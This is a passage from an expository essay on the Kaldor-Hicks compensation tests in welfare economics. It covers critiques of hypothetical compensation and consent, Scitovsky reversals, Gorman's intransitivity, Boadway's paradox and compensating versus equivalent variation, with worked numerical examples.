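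Using logarithms is optional. Someone who thinks a pound counts the same whoever has it will rank y level with y* and can accept the whole argument. Kanbur thinks this is the only logic that seems to work when the losers are not compensated, and he asks why economists who rely on it do not state the value judgement openly and allow other weights too. An economist who refuses to compare the owner with the tenants can reject the logarithms, but the same refusal leaves them no grounds for asserting premise 4.

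Premise 4 also has an implication its supporters may not want. If the owner pays each tenant 10 in the spring, then charges each a fee of 10 in the autumn for nothing in return, the fee turns y* into y. If y is no worse than y*, the fee has not harmed society as a whole. By the same reasoning, no costless transfer from poor people to a rich one would harm society as a whole.

A more careful defender of the argument can admit that y is worse than y* and claim only that the difference is smaller than the improvement from x to y*. This is true of some policies, but showing that it is true of a given policy requires measuring both differences, and measuring the one between y and y* means comparing what gainers keep with what losers lack. In the example, moving from x to y* adds 0.002 to the sum of logarithms, and withholding the payment subtracts 1.04.

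Some people would object to premise 4 even if the example involved no gap between rich and poor. Kanbur imagines two equally poor people and a reform that gives one of them 100 and costs the other 30. The government could redesign the reform, at a cost of 10, so that each gains 30. He prefers the redesigned version, although the total gain falls from 70 to 60, because he is unwilling to let one poor person's gain offset another's loss. Giving the poor higher weights would not meet his objection, because he objects to aggregation itself. He accepts that critics will say this risks paralysing policy, and replies that a value judgement "cannot be held hostage to practicality".

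### Redundant or unconvincing

Sen (2000), in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, concluded that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the gainers pay, the outcome already includes the payments and is plainly a Pareto improvement, so no compensation test is needed. If they do not pay, Sen finds it unclear in what sense society has improved. He imagines someone telling a "dear loser" that the missing money is "merely a difference in distribution", which is how premise 4 would sound to a tenant.

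Kanbur similarly argues that the test adds nothing to the Pareto criterion when compensation is paid, and that the logic behind its verdict is unclear when compensation is not paid. The legal scholar Matthew Adler applies the point to regulation in an essay for The Regulatory Review. If a regulation is a Pareto improvement, officials can establish that directly. If it isn't, the fact that some transfer would make it one does not justify the regulation when nobody intends to make the transfer.

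A government can use the Kaldor test before deciding on a policy to check whether the gains are large enough to compensate everyone who would lose, so calling the test redundant is slightly too strong. In the example, the test shows that the owner can afford to repay the tenants. If the fence had raised the owner's income by only 80, no payment from the owner could have made the fence a Pareto improvement. The test is therefore useful for planning compensation, but it does not help to justify leaving it unpaid.

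### Economists and the harm they recommend

Suppose an economist advises the owner's government to allow the fence, knowing that nobody will pay the tenants. The tenants' loss would be an example of what DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, calls "econogenic harm", the harm that economists cause while trying to do good. He models the term on "iatrogenic", which describes harm that doctors cause to their patients. He argues that medicine has long confronted such harm, while economics has a test that lets economists set it aside.

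DeMartino's main example is the turn to free markets in the 1980s and 1990s, when leading economists recommended rapid reform in poor and formerly communist countries although they expected many people to lose. Because they expected output to grow, the reforms passed the Kaldor-Hicks test regardless of who lost. DeMartino reports that Jeffrey Sachs advised Polish legislators in 1989 to work out how much society could take and then "move three times quicker than that". He thinks the speed was meant to get the reforms through before the likely victims could organise against them. If he is right, economists were treating the losers' refusal as an obstacle, even though the test appeals to people because they imagine a deal the losers would accept.

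The medical comparison can be taken further than DeMartino takes it. A surgeon usually has the patient's consent and, like the dentist in Rawls's example, hurts the person who stands to benefit. An economist who recommends a reform that leaves its losers uncompensated has usually not asked them, and the benefit goes to other people.

DeMartino assumes, without trying to show, that the reforms did serious harm. He does not think that economists should recommend only harmless policies. Advising against a reform can also leave people badly off, as the buyers of bread were under the Corn Laws. His criticism is strongest as a point about responsibility. An economist who knows that the losers will get no compensation is recommending y, and cannot answer for the effects of y by describing y*.

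DeMartino also attacks premise 1, which most other critics do not dispute. The premise assumes that some sum of money would restore each loser's former level of wellbeing. Economists guarantee this by assuming that people's preferences are continuous, so that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. DeMartino argues that some injuries call for something other than money, such as an apology or public recognition, and that some injuries cannot be repaired at all. Where he is right, y* does not exist and the argument fails at premise 1.

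### Consent that nobody gave

The tenants did not agree to the fence, though they presumably would have if the owner had offered them 11 each. Adler, in *Incommensurability and cost-benefit analysis*, likens the unpaid test to moral theories that rely on this kind of hypothetical consent. People can change what others are allowed to do to them by consenting or promising, but only if they really do consent or promise. Adler concludes that the gainers' mere ability to pay is "no moral reason whatsoever" for a project that lowers overall wellbeing.

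Dworkin gives the classic statement of the objection in *The Original Position*. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people ignorant of their own talents and social position would choose them. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, two people discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. One proposes abandoning the hand, and the other, who is about to win, refuses. Perhaps the second player would have accepted the proposal before the game, but this only draws attention to its fairness, which is the real argument for it.

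In other cases, the fact that someone would have agreed does not even point to a good argument. Dworkin imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday merely because he would have accepted that price on Monday.

The tenants are in a worse position than the painting's owner. A court that enforced the imaginary sale would at least make the buyer pay the $100, whereas the unpaid test would let the buyer take the painting and keep the money. The tenants would have accepted a fence together with a payment, so their hypothetical consent is to y*, and there is no reason to think they would have agreed to y.

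Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one. The man loses nothing by not being asked, because he would have agreed then and there to exactly what the doctor does. The tenants, by contrast, can be asked, and they would say no.

Legal scholars had a similar dispute about whether courts should adopt the rules that produce the most wealth. Craswell (1992), in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, recounts an exchange between Richard Posner and Jules Coleman. Posner argued that efficient rules are justified both by their efficiency and by the fact that everyone affected could rationally consent to them. Coleman answered that if people would consent to a rule because it is efficient, their consent adds nothing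 to the justification from efficiency.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, defends hypothetical consent against Dworkin. She accepts that it doesn't bind people as a real promise does, but thinks this matters only where we would expect a duty to rest on real consent. The duty not to harm people needlessly doesn't depend on anyone's agreement, so a philosopher can explain that duty by asking what suitably idealised people would accept.

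Her defence would support the compensation test only if idealised people would accept the test as a general rule for choosing policies before they knew whether they would be owners or tenants. That is a different argument, based on prior consent to a rule, and it requires a reason why each of them could expect to do well under the rule. The fact that this owner could pay these tenants is not such a reason.

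### Claiming only efficiency

Some economists accept these objections and reply that the test was never meant to show that society is better off. They say it shows only that a change is efficient, which was also Graaff's view of Kaldor's test. They therefore give up premise 4 and the conclusion, and keep only the claim that the gains could be shared so that nobody loses.

Although Sen is scathing about compensation tests, he thinks we can learn something about efficiency from what people are willing to pay. If someone could have either of two things and would pay much more for one, giving them the other is a waste, and we can know this without comparing them with anyone else.

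People rarely use "efficient" as a neutral description. According to Glick and Lozada, most scholars of law and economics claim to take their definition of efficiency from Kaldor and Hicks, but actually use one that comes from the nineteenth-century idea of consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would pay for a good and what they do pay. A judge who hears that a rule is efficient may think everyone gains from it, when it means only that the total, measured in money, has gone up.

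Lozada shows that a change can pass the Kaldor test while making everybody worse off. In his version of the test, which doesn't mention gainers or losers, a policy passes if, once it is in place, some further change could leave at least one person better off than at the start and nobody worse off. An increase in the total stock of goods passes this test even if everyone loses by it.

Suppose that Ann drinks only tea and Ben drinks only coffee, and each begins with 10 packets of the drink they like. A reform raises the total stock to 12 packets of each drink, but leaves Ann with 4 packets of tea and 8 of coffee, and Ben with 8 of tea and 4 of coffee. Both are worse off. But if they swapped Ann's coffee for Ben's tea, each would have 12 packets of what they like, so the reform passes the compensation test.

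In this case premise 4 is false even by the Pareto criterion, because Ann and Ben both prefer the outcome with the swap. A defender can exclude such cases by requiring that somebody gain from the change as it stands. But the example shows that "efficient" in this sense describes only what people could do with the goods after the change, and the change may be bad if they never do it.

### Money totals as evidence

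Another way to defend the test is to treat it as evidence that society is better off, not as a definition of being better off. The distinction goes back to an early criticism by I. M. D. Little. In an essay for Econlib, Anthony de Jasay recalls that Little's *Critique of Welfare Economics* objected that Kaldor and Hicks had proposed a definition of a good change rather than a test for one. A single case like that of the tenants refutes the rule as a definition, but a rule used as evidence can be wrong about the tenants and still be right most of the time.

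Adler assumes that cost-benefit analysis fails as a moral criterion. His example is a factory device that gives rich people far away a prettier sunset but causes lung trouble in poor neighbours. The rich would pay more for this trivial pleasure than the poor would accept for the serious harm. But officials have limited knowledge and sometimes pursue aims of their own, so a simple procedure that outsiders can check may do more good than an instruction to maximise wellbeing. In *Rethinking cost-benefit analysis* (1999), Adler and Eric Posner base their defence of cost-benefit analysis on overall wellbeing and not on the Kaldor-Hicks principle.

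The evidence is reliable only if an extra unit of money adds roughly as much to the winners' utility as to the losers'. If the owner and all ten tenants in the earlier example each had an income of 1,000, the owner's gain of 120 would add about 0.113 to the sum of logarithms, and the tenants' losses of 10 each would subtract about 0.101. The fence would then pass the test and also raise total utility. If the owner gained only 105, the fence would still pass while lowering total utility, but only slightly.

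Marshall had defended his own money totals in a similar way. Friedman explains in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics* that Marshall expected differences in how much money matters to people to average out when a change affected many of them. This is plausible if the winners are sometimes richer than the losers and sometimes poorer. But if the winners are usually richer, adding more people or more projects will not remove the error.

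Bronsteen, Buccafusco and Masur (2013), in *Well-Being Analysis vs. Cost-Benefit Analysis*, think the errors are systematic. Analysts convert people's preferences, many of them hypothetical, into money, and then treat the money as a measure of quality of life. They propose measuring quality of life more directly. *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* makes a similar proposal. It calls cost-benefit analysis "a mere proxy for welfare" and urges governments to study welfare itself and ask who gains and who loses. A defender of cost-benefit analysis could answer that a direct measure would have errors too, so the choice depends on which method is more accurate in practice.

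This is the most promising of the replies, but it makes two large concessions. An economist who treats a money total as good evidence of wellbeing needs some idea of how wellbeing compares across people, and Robbins had ruled out such comparisons. Once the total serves as evidence, it also no longer matters whether the gainers could compensate the losers. The total for the fence would be the same if the law banned all transfers between owners and tenants. Some supporters of cost-benefit analysis accept this, and Zerbe and Scott suggest no longer using potential compensation to justify the analysis.

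### What society could still choose

In the remaining reply, the possibility of payment itself matters. *Welfare Economics*, an essay on the website Interfluidity, describes a country that opens its borders to trade. It has more wine and more cloth than before, but its skilled cloth-makers have to become grape-pickers and can afford less of both. If the country can still share the extra goods with them, one might say it is better placed than it was, even if it has not yet done so.

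A better set of options is worth something, but moving to y adds to society's options only if the payment has to wait until the gains have arrived, for example because the gainers cannot borrow against them. Otherwise, y* was already available in x. The country could have chosen free trade with compensation from the start, just as the owner could have built the fence and paid the tenants at once.

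In that case, the value of moving to y depends on how likely the payment is. Suppose the owner builds the fence now and may pay each tenant 10 soon afterwards. If we judge the gamble by the average sum of logarithms, the fence is worth building only if the chance of payment is above 99.8 per cent. If the owner would pay 11 each, so that the tenants share in the surplus, the required chance is still about 91 per cent. Less unequal incomes would lower these figures, but the gainers' ability to pay does not make payment more likely.

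The payment must also be feasible. *Agglomeration and welfare of the Krugman model in a continuous space* (2022) examines a model in which manufacturing either gathers in one city or spreads across the country. In one part of the analysis, the farm workers who gain most from keeping it spread out would have to compensate the manufacturing workers and the other farm workers who prefer it in the city. But these payments would change the prices on which the calculation rests, so the scheme isn't feasible, a problem that adding up gains and losses at existing prices would not have revealed.

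De Jasay asks why, if the gains exceed the losses, nobody has already made the deal. His example is a dam that would flood a valley's farmland to supply nearby towns with electricity. If the power were worth more than the land, he argues, an entrepreneur could buy out the farmers and sell the electricity, leaving no losers. Anyone who attributes the lack of a deal to negotiating costs needs to explain why those costs stop private buyers but not the state.

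De Jasay's question has ordinary answers. One farmer can block a private deal by holding out for a ruinous price, whereas a government can settle with hundreds of people under a single rule. A landowner who is legally free to put up a fence also doesn't need to bargain with the tenants, so the lack of a deal does not show that the owner couldn't afford one. Still, the question is a challenge for anyone who appeals to what society could choose. If the obstacles to payment are small, the government should explain why it isn't paying, and if they are large, the option to pay is worth much less than the test suggests.

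Kanbur concludes that governments should design reforms as packages. He would combine freer trade with short-term compensation and longer-term training for people who lose their jobs, and the privatisation of a utility with protection for its poor customers. He admits that such packages require a lot of information, often at short notice, and that most will still leave some people worse off. But a government that adopts one makes some of the payments that would otherwise be only possible, and the closer it comes to full compensation, the less it needs premise 4.

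## Contradictory verdicts from the tests

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that the Kaldor test can approve a change and then, once the change has happened, approve undoing it. Economists call this a Scitovsky reversal. In such cases the test doesn't give the definite answer that the dispute over premise 4 presupposes.

### Approving a change and its undoing

Adam and Eve share a stock of two goods, X and Y. Adam's utility is 2X + Y, so he would give up two units of Y for one of X. Eve's is X + 2Y, so she would give up two units of X for one of Y. The utilities represent only each person's own preferences and are not compared between Adam and Eve.

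| Situation | Adam holds | Eve holds | Adam's utility | Eve's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: 10 X and 4 Y | 4 X | 6 X, 4 Y | 8 | 14 |
| Q: 4 X and 10 Y | 4 X, 8 Y | 2 Y | 16 | 4 |
| Q*: Q after Adam hands over 7 Y | 4 X, 1 Y | 9 Y | 9 | 18 |
| P*: P after Eve hands over 5 X | 9 X | 1 X, 4 Y | 18 | 9 |

Suppose society is in P and someone proposes moving to Q. Adam would gain and Eve would lose, but in Q Adam could give Eve 7 Y, leaving him at 9 and her at 18. Both figures are higher than in P, so the move passes the Kaldor test.

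Suppose the society has moved to Q, Adam has not compensated Eve, and someone proposes going back. Eve would now gain and Adam would lose. In P she could give him 5 X, bringing his total to 9 X. He would then be at 18 and she at 9, both higher than in Q, so the move back also passes the test. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Scitovsky called a result of this kind "absurd".

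The reversal happens because each situation's stock of goods better suits the other situation's distribution. P has mostly X, which Adam prefers, but Eve owns most of the goods. Q has mostly Y, which Eve prefers, but Adam owns most of the goods.

A utility possibility frontier makes this exact by showing the best combinations of utility levels that people can reach by dividing a given stock. The frontier for P's stock starts with Adam holding everything, at 24, and Eve at 0. He hands over the Y first, because each unit lowers his utility by 1 and raises hers by 2. When all 4 Y have gone, he is at 20 and she is at 8. He then hands over the X, each unit of which lowers his utility by 2 and raises hers by 1, until he is at 0 and she is at 18. The same procedure for Q's stock runs from (18, 0) through (8, 20) to (0, 24).

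| Adam's utility | Eve's best utility with P's stock | Eve's best utility with Q's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 24 |
| 8 | 14 | 20 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 20 | 8 | Adam cannot reach 20 |

The two frontiers cross where both people are at 12. P, at (8, 14), is on its own frontier but inside Q's, where Eve could have 20 with the other person still at 8. Q, at (16, 4), is on its own frontier but inside P's, where Eve could have 10 with the other person still at 16. A move passes the Kaldor test whenever its starting point lies inside the destination's frontier, so the moves from P to Q and from Q to P both pass.

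Crossing frontiers do not always produce a reversal. If the two situations had been P* and Q*, each would lie outside the other's frontier, and the Kaldor test would reject both moves. The Hicks test would then approve both, because it approves a move exactly when the Kaldor test does not approve the return move. Each test can therefore approve both a move and its return, but in different cases.

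### The double test and Gorman's chain

Scitovsky's remedy was to require both tests. A change is an improvement if the Kaldor test approves it and does not approve undoing it. This removes reversals by definition, but it cannot rank P and Q, because a move in either direction passes one half of the test and fails the other.

The double test creates a new problem because it is not transitive, as Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*. It can rank option A above B and B above C without ranking A above C, so someone who applies it consistently can still reach inconsistent judgements.

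In a third situation, R, there are 4 X and 8 Y. Adam holds 3 X, and Eve holds 1 X and 8 Y, so Adam's utility is 6 and Eve's is 17.

- **From P to R.** Using R's stock, Adam could have 4 X and half a unit of Y while Eve has the remaining 7.5 Y. That gives 8.5 and 15, which is better for both than P. Going back fails, because P's stock cannot give Eve 17 while leaving Adam at 6. R beats P.
- **From R to Q.** Q's stock is R's with 2 Y added, so it can make both people better off than in R. Going back fails, because R's stock can raise Adam to 16 only if he has everything and Eve has nothing. Q beats R.
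- **From P to Q.** Both directions pass the Kaldor test, so Q does not beat P.

A government that applied the double test one step at a time would move from P to R and then to Q, taking Eve from 14 to 4. It would refuse to move from P to Q directly. The three situations do not form a cycle, since P does not beat Q either, but the outcome depends on which proposals come up and in what order.

A second oddity in the example is that the double test ranks R above P but does not rank Q above P, although Q has everything that R has and 2 more Y. The verdict depends on how people happen to divide the goods in each situation.

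### Samuelson's stricter demand

Samuelson (1950), in *Evaluation of Real National Income*, objected to Scitovsky's test for this reason. He argued that the comparison should cover every possible division of the goods in both situations, so that one situation offers more than another only if its whole frontier lies outside the other's. Q's stock meets this condition against R's, but neither meets it against P's.

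Samuelson's criterion never contradicts itself, because if one frontier lies outside a second, and the second lies outside a third, then the first also lies outside the third. But it gives no ranking when frontiers cross. It also requires an economist to know how people would fare under divisions that nobody has tried. Chambers and Echenique (2022), in *Empirical Welfare Economics*, find that records of what people bought at given prices typically yield highly incomplete comparisons.

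Samuelson's main target was the habit of treating a rise in national income as a rise in welfare. In both P and R, Eve holds some of each good, which she is willing to do only if one X trades for half a unit of Y. At that price, P's stock is worth 9 units of Y and R's is worth 10. National income is therefore higher in R, whichever year's prices the statistician uses, because the price is the same in both situations. Yet the frontiers of P and R cross. If Adam received most of the goods, both people could be better off with P's stock than with R's.

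Even where Samuelson's criterion applies, it compares only the distributions that each situation makes possible. Q's whole frontier lies outside R's, so the society could make both people better off than they were in R. But in the actual move from R to Q, Eve falls from 17 to 4.

### Little's judgement about distribution

I. M. D. Little thought that no compensation test could avoid the question of who gets the goods. In a passage quoted in HET Website's *The Paretian System*, he doubted that many people in England would say the community had grown wealthier if the rich gained enough to overcompensate the poor without actually compensating them. Unlike Robbins, he held that comparisons of different people's satisfaction are "empirical judgments about the real world".

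His own criterion adds an explicit judgement about distribution. A change is an improvement if it passes either the Kaldor or the Hicks test and the resulting distribution is no worse. If the move from P to Q passes the Kaldor test, then Q* is better than P for everyone. If someone also judges that Q, with its actual distribution, is at least as good as Q*, then Q is better than P.

The added judgement prevents the reversal. To approve the move to Q, a person must hold that Q is at least as good as Q*. To approve the move back by the same route, that person must hold that P is at least as good as P*. Together with the two Pareto improvements, this would mean that

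Q is at least as good as Q*, Q* is better than P, P is at least as good as P*, and P* is better than Q.

A person with consistent views can approve either move or neither, but cannot accept the whole chain. Here most people would probably hesitate over the first link, since Q* would give Eve 18 and Q gives her 4.

That first link is premise 4. Little still needed it, but he required anyone who relies on it to say so. The compensation test still allows a division of labour, even though anyone who can rank Q against Q* is already ranking situations in which one person is better off and the other worse off, and could perhaps compare P and Q directly. An economist can report that Q* is available and better for everyone than P, and voters can decide how much it matters that they will get Q instead.

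Abram Bergson had gone further in 1938 by proposing that economists write down a complete social welfare function. If the function gives each situation a number, no reversal or broken chain can occur, because the ordering of numbers is transitive. But whoever chooses the function has to make every judgement about distribution in advance. *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice* (Bhattacharya and Komarova, 2022) attributes the widespread use of such functions in applied work on public finance to the problems with compensation tests, including Scitovsky reversals.

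### Compensating and equivalent variation

In practice economists usually measure each person's gain or loss in money and add up the results, rather than listing bundles of goods. Hicks devised the two standard measures.

The compensating variation is the amount of money that, after the change and at the new prices, one could take from a person and leave them exactly as well off as before. The equivalent variation is the amount that, without the change and at the old prices, one would have to give a person to make them as well off as the change would have. Both are positive for gains and negative for losses. One corresponds to willingness to pay and the other to willingness to accept, but which is which switches between gainers and losers, as Lozada (2024) explains in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*.

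| Measure | For someone who gains | For someone who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating variation | The most the person would pay for the change | Minus the least the person would accept to put up with it |
| Equivalent variation | The least the person would accept to forgo the change | Minus the most the person would pay to prevent it |

The compensating variation corresponds to the Kaldor test and the equivalent variation to the Hicks test. In the earlier airfield case, the compensating variations are £300 for the airline and −£500 for the villager, a total of −£200. The equivalent variations are £300 and −£200, a total of £100.

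The two can differ widely even for one person. Suppose a man has £100 a week and always spends half of it on bread. The price of a loaf falls from £4 to £1. His utility is the square root of the product of the number of loaves he buys and the money he has for other things, so the price fall doubles his utility.

At the new price he could reach his old utility with £50 of his £100 income, so the compensating variation is £50. At the old price he would need £200 to reach his new utility, so the equivalent variation is £100. If the price then goes back up to £4, the compensating variation is −£100. The two compensating variations add up to −£50 even though he is back where he began, a result that Feldman says "should puzzle and disturb the reader".

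This is a problem only if one expects the amounts to add up over a series of changes. For any single change, each measure is positive when a person prefers the new situation and negative when he prefers the old. The serious problem arises when economists add one person's figure to another's.

### Boadway's paradox

The natural way to apply the Kaldor test in money is to add everyone's compensating variations and approve the change if the total is positive. Boadway (1974), in *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, showed that a change and its reversal can both pass this monetary test even where neither passes the Kaldor test applied to the goods themselves.

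Adam and Eve keep their earlier preferences but now have a fixed stock of 10 X and 10 Y to divide. The table shows two divisions. Both are Pareto optimal, so neither person can gain from further exchange unless the other loses. At the given prices, neither wants to trade.

| Division | Adam holds | Eve holds | Utilities | Price of X | Price of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 X | 6 X, 10 Y | 8 and 26 | £1 | £2 |
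| N | 10 X, 6 Y | 4 Y | 26 and 8 | £2 | £1 |

After the move from M to N, Adam's holdings are worth £26 at N's prices. He could reach his old utility of 8 by spending £8, so his compensating variation is £18. Eve's holdings are worth £4. She would have to spend at least £13, on 13 Y, to reach her old utility of 26, so her compensating variation is −£9. The total is £9, so the move appears to be an improvement.

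The example is symmetrical, so the move from N back to M also has a total of £9. Yet M and N are two divisions of the same goods. No payment after either move could leave both people better off than before.

Suppose Adam tries to compensate Eve in N. He can give her all 6 of his Y, which puts them both at 20. To restore her to 26 he must also give her 6 X, which brings him down to 8. They are then back in M, and his £18 gain has gone. The surplus depended on prices that would change if anyone tried to share it. Eve's compensation was valued at £9 on the assumption that she could buy 13 Y at £1 each, but only 10 Y exist.

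This is not a freak case. When people divide a fixed stock of goods, their new holdings and their old holdings have the same total value at the new prices. But each person's old holdings cost at least as much as the cheapest bundle that gives the same utility. Therefore

sum of compensating variations = value of the stock − sum of the cheapest ways to restore everyone's old utility ≥ 0.

In the example, the stock is worth £30 at N's prices. The cheapest ways to restore the old utilities cost £8 and £13, so the sum of compensating variations is £9. This sum is positive whenever relative prices differ between the two divisions and people are willing to substitute the cheaper good for the more expensive one. An analyst who relied on it would therefore recommend nearly every move from one Pareto optimal division to another, in either direction. The sum of equivalent variations has the opposite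 bias, because a person's equivalent variation for a move is minus their compensating variation for the return. In the example it is −£9 each way, so an analyst who used it would recommend staying at whichever division was the starting point.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) stated the general result in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*. When a government can make lump-sum transfers, which are payments that do not depend on anything the recipient does, the sum of compensating variations is positive for every potential Pareto improvement. Even then, the sum can also be positive for a change that is not a potential Pareto improvement.

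The sum must be positive if some division of the new stock would make at least one person better off than before and nobody worse off. The bundles in that division would together be worth more than the cheapest bundles that restore everyone's old utility, and since they use up the whole stock, the stock must be worth more too. But a positive sum doesn't guarantee that such a division exists, because the cheapest bundles may together require more of some good than there is, as with Eve's 13 Y.

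So a positive total does not establish a potential Pareto improvement, although a negative total rules one out. This is a problem in practice because analysts ordinarily use a positive total to recommend a project. The money test is also less consistent than the Kaldor test it is used in place of. Whenever a move and its reversal both pass the Kaldor test, both totals must be positive, and in Boadway's case both totals are positive even though neither move passes.

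### Doing without money

If changing prices cause the contradictions, perhaps economists should value things without prices, as Lozada tries to do. In his model, Smith and Jones own apples and bananas, and a policy transfers some of Smith's bananas to Jones. Lozada measures how many apples Jones would give for the bananas and how many Smith would need in return.

The contradictions remain, since for one set of preferences a policy and its reversal both pass the Kaldor test and both fail the Hicks test. Sometimes there is no figure for the compensation, because Smith may need more apples than the economy contains, or no number of apples may be enough for him.

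Lozada also finds that the Hicks test can approve a move from a Pareto optimum to a division from which both people could still gain by trading. He concludes that the test does not deserve the name "potential Pareto". The finding depends on his rule that people may pay only in apples. If Smith could offer any mixture of apples and bananas, he could always propose a division that both preferred to the new one, and the move would fail the test. But real compensation also usually comes in one form, money, which does not always buy what the loser has lost.

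Another of his results does not depend on that rule. He gives a case in which two successive moves, each passing the Kaldor test, transfer everything Smith owns to Jones. If the two have not made an exchange that would benefit both, giving the whole stock to Jones passes the test, because Jones could give Smith the bundle that exchange would have left him with and still be better off than before.

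Once Jones has everything, the division is Pareto optimal, since nobody can help Smith without taking something from Jones. Giving anything back to Smith therefore fails the Kaldor test. In the same economy, two moves that pass Lozada's Hicks test take almost everything from Jones instead. Who ends up with the goods would depend on which test the government used and who chose the proposals.

The verdict can also depend on the unit of account. Lozada reports a 1997 model by Kjell Arne Brekke in which a project passes when analysts count benefits in one good and fails when they count in another. Suppose Adam and Eve do not trade with each other, and a project raises Adam's utility by 4 and lowers Eve's by 6. In units of good Y, he gains 4 and she loses 3, so the project passes. In units of good X, he gains 2 and she loses 6, so it fails. Counting in Y favours Adam because he values each unit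 of Y less than Eve does, so the same gain in utility equals more units of Y for him. Brekke concluded that counting in money favours those who value money least.

### When the contradictions vanish

Feldman lists the circumstances in which economists can add up gains and losses without contradicting themselves.

1. There is only one good. The total then simply goes up or down. Much of law and economics assumes this when it tells judges to maximise wealth.
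2. There are several goods, but the change leaves their relative prices as they were. A bundle then works like a single good. Cost-benefit studies usually assume this.
3. Relative prices change, but nobody responds by switching from dearer goods to cheaper ones.
4. People have identical preferences of a kind called homothetic, which means that as their incomes rise at given prices, they go on buying goods in the same proportions.

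The last condition can be relaxed slightly. According to *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, consistency requires almost identical quasi-homothetic preferences. This means people may differ in what they buy first, but each extra pound must go on the same mixture of goods whoever receives it. Moving money from one person to another then leaves demand, and therefore prices, unchanged. Adam and Eve's preferences are very far from meeting this condition.

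Rich and poor households spend an extra pound differently, so the fourth condition does not help with most policies. The second is more promising. A bypass, for example, saves drivers time without noticeably changing the price of bread relative to shoes. If the price of a loaf in the earlier example fell by only 1 per cent, from £4 to £3.96, the compensating variation would be 50.1p and the equivalent variation 50.4p. They would differ by about half of 1 per cent, whereas the equivalent variation was twice the compensating variation when the price fell by three quarters. For a project that changes prices this little, the two measures could lead to opposite verdicts only if total gains and total losses were almost equal.

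This is a good answer for small projects. Feldman, who finds all the compensation criteria "fundamentally disappointing" in theory, accepts that applied economists must hope price changes are not too large and make "a leap of faith". But Hicks observed that ordinary economic reforms change prices. The purpose of repealing the Corn Laws was to lower the price of bread. Consistency also does not settle who should bear the losses. The example of the owner and the tenants contains no contradictions, because income is the only good, but the fence makes ten poor people poorer.

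Some economists defend the tests more broadly. Schmitz and Zerbe (2008), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis*, call the occurrence of reversals "severely limited". Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, argue that reversals occur only between second-best situations, in which society produces the wrong mix of goods for the people who will consume them. They were answering lawyers and philosophers who had used the paradox to discredit cost-benefit analysis.

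The defenders' argument applies to Adam and Eve if land that grows one unit of X could grow one unit of Y instead, and vice versa. In P, Eve has 6 X that she would gladly replace with 6 Y, which would raise her to 20 and leave Adam at 8. In Q, Adam has 8 Y that he would gladly replace with 8 X, which would raise him to 24 and leave Eve at 4. The defenders see no reason for anyone to stop at P or Q. Once both changes are made, neither situation passes the Kaldor test against the other, so the reversal disappears.

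One reason is that governments usually choose between imperfect alternatives, since taxes, monopolies and the cost of negotiation keep production from reaching the ideal. Just and colleagues acknowledge that some economists regard first-best situations as unattainable and prefer to include unavoidable costs when defining the best attainable production. This restores consistency, but the test can then no longer determine whether (8, 20) is better than (24, 4). They accept this because, in their view, no objective criterion can rank distributions of income.

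They made a bolder claim about normal goods, which people buy more of as they get richer. They reasoned that, for such goods, each person's equivalent variation is at least as large as the compensating variation. If the compensating variations add up to a positive total, the equivalent variations must too, so the reverse move fails. They concluded that, with given production possibilities, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people buy less of as they get richer.

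A year later they withdrew the claim. *Scitovsky reversals in benefit-cost analysis with normal goods* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2013) explains that the relation between the two measures holds for a single consumer but not necessarily once production enters the model. The paper includes a diagram of a case in which both goods are normal and a reversal occurs. Something similar happens in Boadway's paradox, where Adam's compensating variation is £18 and his equivalent variation is only £9.

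Along with the correction, Just and colleagues offered a new defence. They argued that a reversal requires the two people to have nearly opposite preferences, so that a luxury for one is a necessity for the other. They thought this highly unlikely, and gave this as the reason empirical studies rarely if ever find the paradox.

This requirement seems too strict. The verdicts can contradict each other if two people simply have different tastes and the change makes a different one of them rich. Suppose Adam always spends two thirds of his income on X and the rest on Y, while Eve always does the reverse. Because these shares never change, neither good is a luxury or a necessity for either of them. There are about 10 units of each good. If Eve has nine tenths of all income, one X trades for roughly 0.6 Y, so giving up a tenth of a unit of X for a tenth of a unit of Y would leave a surplus to share.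 If Adam has nine tenths, one X trades for roughly 1.7 Y, and the opposite exchange would leave a surplus. Now compare a situation in which Eve is rich and there is slightly more X with one in which Adam is rich and there is slightly more Y. Each passes the Kaldor test against the other.

The two stocks in this example differ by only about 1 per cent, so a small effect on output does not guarantee a consistent verdict. Consistency depends on whether prices differ much between the two situations, and a large shift of income can change prices even if output hardly changes. A land reform might cause such a shift, but a bypass will not.

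For reforms on that scale, an economist can check for a reversal by also adding up the equivalent variations. If their sum is positive, the compensating variations for the return move have a negative sum, and by Blackorby and Donaldson's result the Kaldor test cannot approve going back. The check does not show that the reform itself passes, because a positive sum of compensating variations is not sufficient. To find out, the economist would have to work out what prices would be after the losers were compensated.

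## Defences that rely on taxes, later gains or prior consent

A bypass that barely changes prices can pass both compensation tests and still ruin the café on the old road. Economists who would leave the café owner unpaid usually point to something outside the project that deals with her loss, such as a decision by the legislature, a change in the income tax, her gains from later projects, or a risk she accepted beforehand. If one of these does make up for the loss, she is actually compensated. These economists rarely argue that the drivers' ability to compensate her is enough by itself.

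### Efficiency for economists, distribution for politicians

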